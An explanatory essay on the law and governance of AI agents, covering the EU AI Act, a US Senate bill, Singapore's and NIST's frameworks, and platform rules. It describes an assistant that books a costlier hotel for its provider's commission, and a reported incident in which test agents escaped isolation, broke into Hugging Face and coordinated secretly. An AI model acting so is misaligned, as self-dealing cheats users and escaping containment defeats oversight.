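An employer can set every limit described so far and still get a poor deal. Suppose the assistant finds the same hotel room for 280 euros on one approved booking site and 300 on another, and books the more expensive one because the assistant's provider earns a commission there. The price is under the cap, no private data has leaked, and the log looks normal. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a similar case, in which an agent with a 500-dollar limit pays 450 dollars for an item it could have bought for 425. They call this the "agentic loyalty problem". A human agent who did the same would break the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act only for the benefit of the person they represent.

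Software has no such duty, so any rule against the commission has to bind the people behind the assistant. That rule could come from existing law, a new statute, a standard or a platform's terms.

| Instrument | Who writes it | How fast it changes | Whom it binds | Who enforces it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Legislatures, with regulators and courts interpreting it | Years for the text, months for a regulator's interpretation | Everyone within its scope, whether or not they use agents | Regulators and courts, through orders, fines and damages |
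| New statute on agents | Legislatures | Usually years | The firms and people it names | The same bodies, sometimes with a new register or licence |
| Standards and guidance | Standards bodies, government agencies and industry | Months for guidance, often years for formal standards | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to them | Customers and auditors, or courts that use them to judge reasonable care |
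| Platform rules | The platform's owner | Days | Anyone who wants to use the platform | The owner, by refusing an app, blocking an agent or closing an account |

These options differ greatly in speed. ByteDance's phone assistant lost access to WeChat within days of its release. Singapore revised its guidance on agents in under four months. The EU took almost eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to pass the amendments that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which was quick for EU legislation.

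### How the EU's AI Act covers agents

The AI Act applies to machine-based systems that have some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of this definition. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers an assistant that asks permission before each step as well as one that never does, and a tool call that books a room influences an environment.

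The duties then depend on what the agent is for. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies to every agent, and the EU's AI Office considers it "particularly relevant" to them. An agent that deals directly with people must also identify itself as an AI. The much heavier high-risk duties apply if the agent is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or has a use on the Act's list, such as recruitment. The company that supplies the language model has separate duties, which increase if the model poses a "systemic risk". The AI Office says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for that classification.

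Companies that sell general-purpose agents cannot know what customers will do with them. Nannini and colleagues advise these companies either to exclude uses such as hiring and credit, in the contract and in the software, or to design for the most strictly regulated use they can foresee. The employer, too, takes on the duties of a provider if it starts using its travel assistant to rank job applicants.

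Nannini and colleagues also identify several gaps.

The provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with its suppliers, but it cannot do this for a tool that the agent finds in an online registry after release. The provider also cannot test every combination of tools in advance. An agent that can choose among ten tools at each of five steps has up to 100,000 (10⁵) possible sequences.

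**Gradual change.** A substantial modification that the provider did not plan for can require a new assessment. Choosing from a list of tools that the provider has tested and documented is not a substantial modification, but an agent that retrains itself on users' data may well need reassessment. The hardest case is an agent whose growing memory slowly changes what it does, because there is no single event to assess.

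An agent that is not high-risk has to meet few safety requirements before release. The EU's general product-safety law probably does not cover software sold without a physical product. The Cyber Resilience Act does, and since September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited weaknesses within 24 hours. But the Act concerns security against attackers, not harm from an agent working normally.

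A revised Product Liability Directive will help some people harmed by agents. It explicitly covers software, does not require victims to prove negligence, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not compensate purely financial losses, so it would not cover the 20 euros the employer lost on the hotel room. For the same reason, Nannini and colleagues' example of the directive at work, a financial agent whose outdated data lead a client to sell at a loss, is doubtful.

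The gaps are harder to work around without official guidance. In April, the AI Office called its views on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues expected the draft European standards to leave out agents that delegate to other agents, memory that lasts across sessions, and tools found during use.

### Changing products without fines

A regulator can sometimes apply a general law to a new product faster than a legislature can write a specific one. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes how the regulator did this with AI products from 2021 to 2025.

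Its supervision unit works separately from formal inquiries. Companies voluntarily discuss a product with the unit while still designing it, and the unit makes recommendations before the product processes anyone's data. The commission calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". The aim is to find serious risks before a product reaches the European market, when it is presumably cheaper to change. The number of discussions about AI rose significantly over the period, partly because of generative AI. The commission's observations cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, most of which also matter for agents.

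Such pressure recently led several companies to commit not to train AI models on private messages, without a fine or a new law. These commitments are not entirely voluntary, because the same regulator can open an inquiry and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The discussions are also largely private, so outsiders mostly have to accept the regulator's own account of what it changed. And the method requires a law that already covers the problem. A data-protection regulator can do little about a hotel commission unless personal data are involved.

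### Proposals for a general law on agents

British law often bases liability on what a person knew, expected or intended. Someone who uses an agent may not know what it will do, which could leave nobody responsible. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) suggests that the government may want a single legal framework to settle accountability, ownership and criminal liability for agents in every sector. It would prefer general principles on criminal liability over separate amendments to the Computer Misuse Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other laws. Where agents disrupt only a particular market, it suggests that sector-specific rules could work better.

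They also suggest that the law could require agents to act in their users' best interests, as it requires of lawyers and doctors. That would cover the hotel commission directly.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European policy institute Interface, proposes a rule for deciding who pays when an agent causes harm. The rule is based on British law for self-driving vehicles, under which the person in the car is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. The paper divides agents into five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, where the user supervises closely, most liability stays with the user. Liability begins to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention. An insurer could compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

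It is sensible for liability to follow control, but the levels are difficult to apply. The travel assistant may search on its own but need approval to pay, so a single trip can involve several levels. Interface would return responsibility to users at these handovers if they can intervene. A provider could then try to shift liability to its customers by adding approval requests, even though people miss many of the errors in them. A court would have to ask whether the user had a realistic chance of noticing the problem.

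The EU has no comparable liability law. The European Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, a study for the European Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk AI instead.

### The American AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate agents for consumers. Under the bill, booking through a large travel site would work roughly like this:

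1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and certifies that it meets the bill's duties.
2. The user appoints the agent as a "custodial user agent", with a defined scope that the user can revoke.
3. The site admits the agent through a separate interface, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. It may not favour an agent of its own.
4. If the site refuses, it reports the refusal to the FTC, which can review it.
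5. The agent keeps a record of its actions in real time. The FTC can remove a provider that breaks the rules from the register and seek civil penalties, possibly for each user affected.

The duties, which users cannot waive, include avoiding self-dealing and following the user's instructions and reasonable expectations. An assistant that chose the more expensive room to earn a commission would therefore almost certainly break the rules. Providers also may not use customers' data for advertising or behavioural profiling.

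The June draft covered platforms with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, according to Goodman's *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), so a small hotel's website would be exempt. The summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), gives the aim as preventing "a market dominated by a few major players".

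The bill leaves out some important cases, such as agents like Perplexity's Comet that control the user's browser and enter a site as the user. It also does not say who bears the loss when a properly registered agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The firm adds that the bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user to a contract, although existing American statutes on electronic contracts answer much of that question.

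When introducing the bill, Warner cited an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into part of the platform's systems. The research organisation METR reported that about 700 agents carried out the attack, and that more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. The incident is a weak argument for this bill, because these were experimental agents in a laboratory and no consumer had appointed them. It does make a strong case for secure testing before release, which another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, would require.

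In July the AI AGENT Act was before the Senate's commerce committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. States are considering narrower rules. A tracker by Steptoe (2026) lists an Illinois bill, HB 3021, that would prohibit certain commercial dealings in which a chatbot or AI agent may mislead consumers. It had not passed by 1 May.

### Singapore's framework for agents

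Guidance can cover agents without waiting for a legislature. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the responsible ministry's announcement, calls it the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. It asks organisations to do four things:

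- assess the risks in advance and limit them, for instance by restricting the agent's tools and data;
- make particular people accountable for the agent;
- build in technical controls;
- enable users to act responsibly.

For the last of these, users should at least know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they are responsible for, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. An employer could give each employee who uses the travel assistant a single page with this information.

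The framework applies to agents an organisation buys as well as those it builds. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An employer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, but it may still be liable if its agent causes harm.

IMDA published version 1.5 of its agentic AI governance framework on 20 May. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that it incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies from PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, among others. Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that the case studies cover multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers, and people's tendency to trust automated results too much. The update responds quickly to practical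 problems, but case studies from willing companies can show only that the advice is workable, not that it prevents harm or that less willing companies will follow it.

### NIST and the route from standard to duty

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February and led by the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has three areas of work. NIST produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-written standards, supports open protocols that let agents work together, and researches agent identity and security. It also develops security tests that could help customers compare products.

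NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that the market may fragment and adoption may suffer without confidence in agents' reliability. NIST also wants to secure American dominance in the technology. These aims partly coincide with the interests of users, who also want reliable agents. But they do not necessarily lead to a rule against commissions, which would reduce some providers' income without making their agents more reliable or compatible.

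The centre has asked for information on security and has planned meetings with particular sectors. One of its projects concerns obstacles to using agents in healthcare, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media. At an event in May, Stevie Bergman of the centre said that organisations need to be able to judge which system best suits their purposes.

A voluntary standard can acquire legal force in several ways. Under the AI Act, a system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The AI AGENT Act would similarly presume that a provider complies if a recognised body has certified it, though an opponent could rebut this with evidence. Interface points out that courts also look at industry standards when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. An employer can also write a standard into its contract with a provider,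 which immediately binds them both.

The people who write standards can thus decide what a general law means in practice. More than 1,000 experts are contributing to the European standards on AI. Large companies can more easily pay staff to attend years of meetings, so small firms and the public may have less influence over standards than over a statute.

### Rules set by platforms

Private companies control three points between an agent and the user's accounts. The app store's owner decides whether people can install the agent. The operating system's maker decides whether the agent may read the screen, use the microphone or control other apps. The owner of the website or app that holds the account decides whether to let the agent in.

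Platform rules can protect users well. Since November 2025, for example, Apple's App Store guidelines have required apps to disclose when they share personal data with outside AI companies and to get explicit permission first. An operating system can also block an agent's access to the microphone, even after a prompt injection. App stores routinely review apps before listing them, while no regulator can check every app before release.

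The platform's owner can also change the rules alone, and may sell a competing agent. Goodman worries that platforms that already influence what people see could use agents to control what people do. Her example is an Amazon customer who uses Alexa. Under Warner's bill, Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa serves the customer's interests, not Amazon's, and would also have to admit rival agents.

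Not everyone affected by a platform's decision can appeal it. A developer whose app Apple rejects can appeal to Apple's own review board, but a person who wanted to use the app has no similar procedure and can only complain or buy another phone. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires many online platforms, including app stores and marketplaces, to handle complaints about suspended accounts. That right covers suspensions over information the user provided, so it may not help someone whose account was closed because they sent an agent to the site. The EU's rules for designated phone systems and its competition law offer another route, but mainly to rival companies. Otherwise the user or provider has to go to court, which is hardly worth the cost for one hotel booking.

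### Whether to try engineering first

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025), an article written for lawyers, responds to scholars who want regulation before agents cause havoc. Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech, think that existing technical and legal controls can meet the demands of law and society if developers keep improving how they train models.

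Desai and Riedl use the law of agency as a list of harms to prevent, without applying its rules directly to software. Human agents behave partly because they fear penalties, which do not deter a program, so Desai and Riedl look for technical equivalents. Much online commerce runs through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain kinds of request. A shop can prevent one of the harms they discuss, an agent ordering a thousand pizzas, by having its API reject any order for more than 20, whoever sends it. Training can make a model refuse harmful tasks, and an explanation before a purchase can give the user a chance to stop it.

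Desai and Riedl also admit that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as developers usually do, does not cover loyalty to the user when the provider has a deal with a seller. Nor does it ensure that a seller knows whom the agent represents. They want developers to train models for both.

The experiments on software checks support part of their case, since a program outside the model stopped almost all the attacks. Engineering can also be used now, while the AI AGENT Act is only a bill. But an agent can bypass the limits in a shop's API by using the shop's website, unless the website has the same limits. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that even a leading developer can fail to contain its own agents.

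A more basic difficulty is that a provider that earns commissions has little reason to train its agent not to favor the options that pay them. The provider could easily test for this bias by offering the agent identical rooms at different prices and counting how often it picks the one that pays a commission, but it might not publish the result. Nannini and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 agent products, which found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Disclosing the commission may not be enough either. Forkast reports that Genasci Smith, Wu and King argued in a Stanford publication in August 2026 that such conflicts are often too opaque for disclosure to protect consumers. They want developers and deployers to have a duty of loyalty.

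Amazon's exclusion of outside shopping agents and Meta's exclusion of rival chatbots suggest that private rules can favour incumbents, although Amazon also had a genuine security concern. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that requiring platforms to give access could also give attackers more ways in. Regulation can favour large companies too, because registration, certification and audits cost a start-up proportionately more. Goodman is encouraged by older American rules that increased competition by making telephone companies accept other firms' equipment and let customers keep their numbers. But she also says that the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Meta and Apple.

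**Are general duties too vague for developers to follow?** Goodman points out that buyers care about several things, including price, quality and ethics. If an agent books a more expensive hotel because it guessed that the user would like a quiet street, an honest mistake may be hard to tell from favouritism. She writes that there are not yet reliable records of why an agent made a choice. She also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the register, after the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

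Europe's experience supports the concern about vagueness. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an "appropriate level of cybersecurity", but many of the standards that engineers could test against are not due until October 2027, about six weeks before the main duties apply. But data minimisation is also a general duty, and regulators have turned it into quite specific advice. A duty of loyalty also has clear cases. For example, an agent can't justify choosing the more expensive of two otherwise identical offers by appealing to the user's deeper preferences.

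Engineering therefore seems the better first choice for limits that the provider has no reason to resist, such as a cap on orders. The case for a statute is stronger where the provider profits from ignoring the user's interests. An employer can already handle the clear cases by contract. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to cover security, logging, incident notification and liability in supplier agreements. A loyalty clause could prohibit payments from sellers from influencing the assistant's choice, and require the assistant to take the cheapest of otherwise identical offers and log the offers it compared. The employer can then check a sample of bookings against the log. Consumers who accept a provider's standard terms can rarely negotiate such a clause, so a statutory duty would matter much more to them than to large employers.
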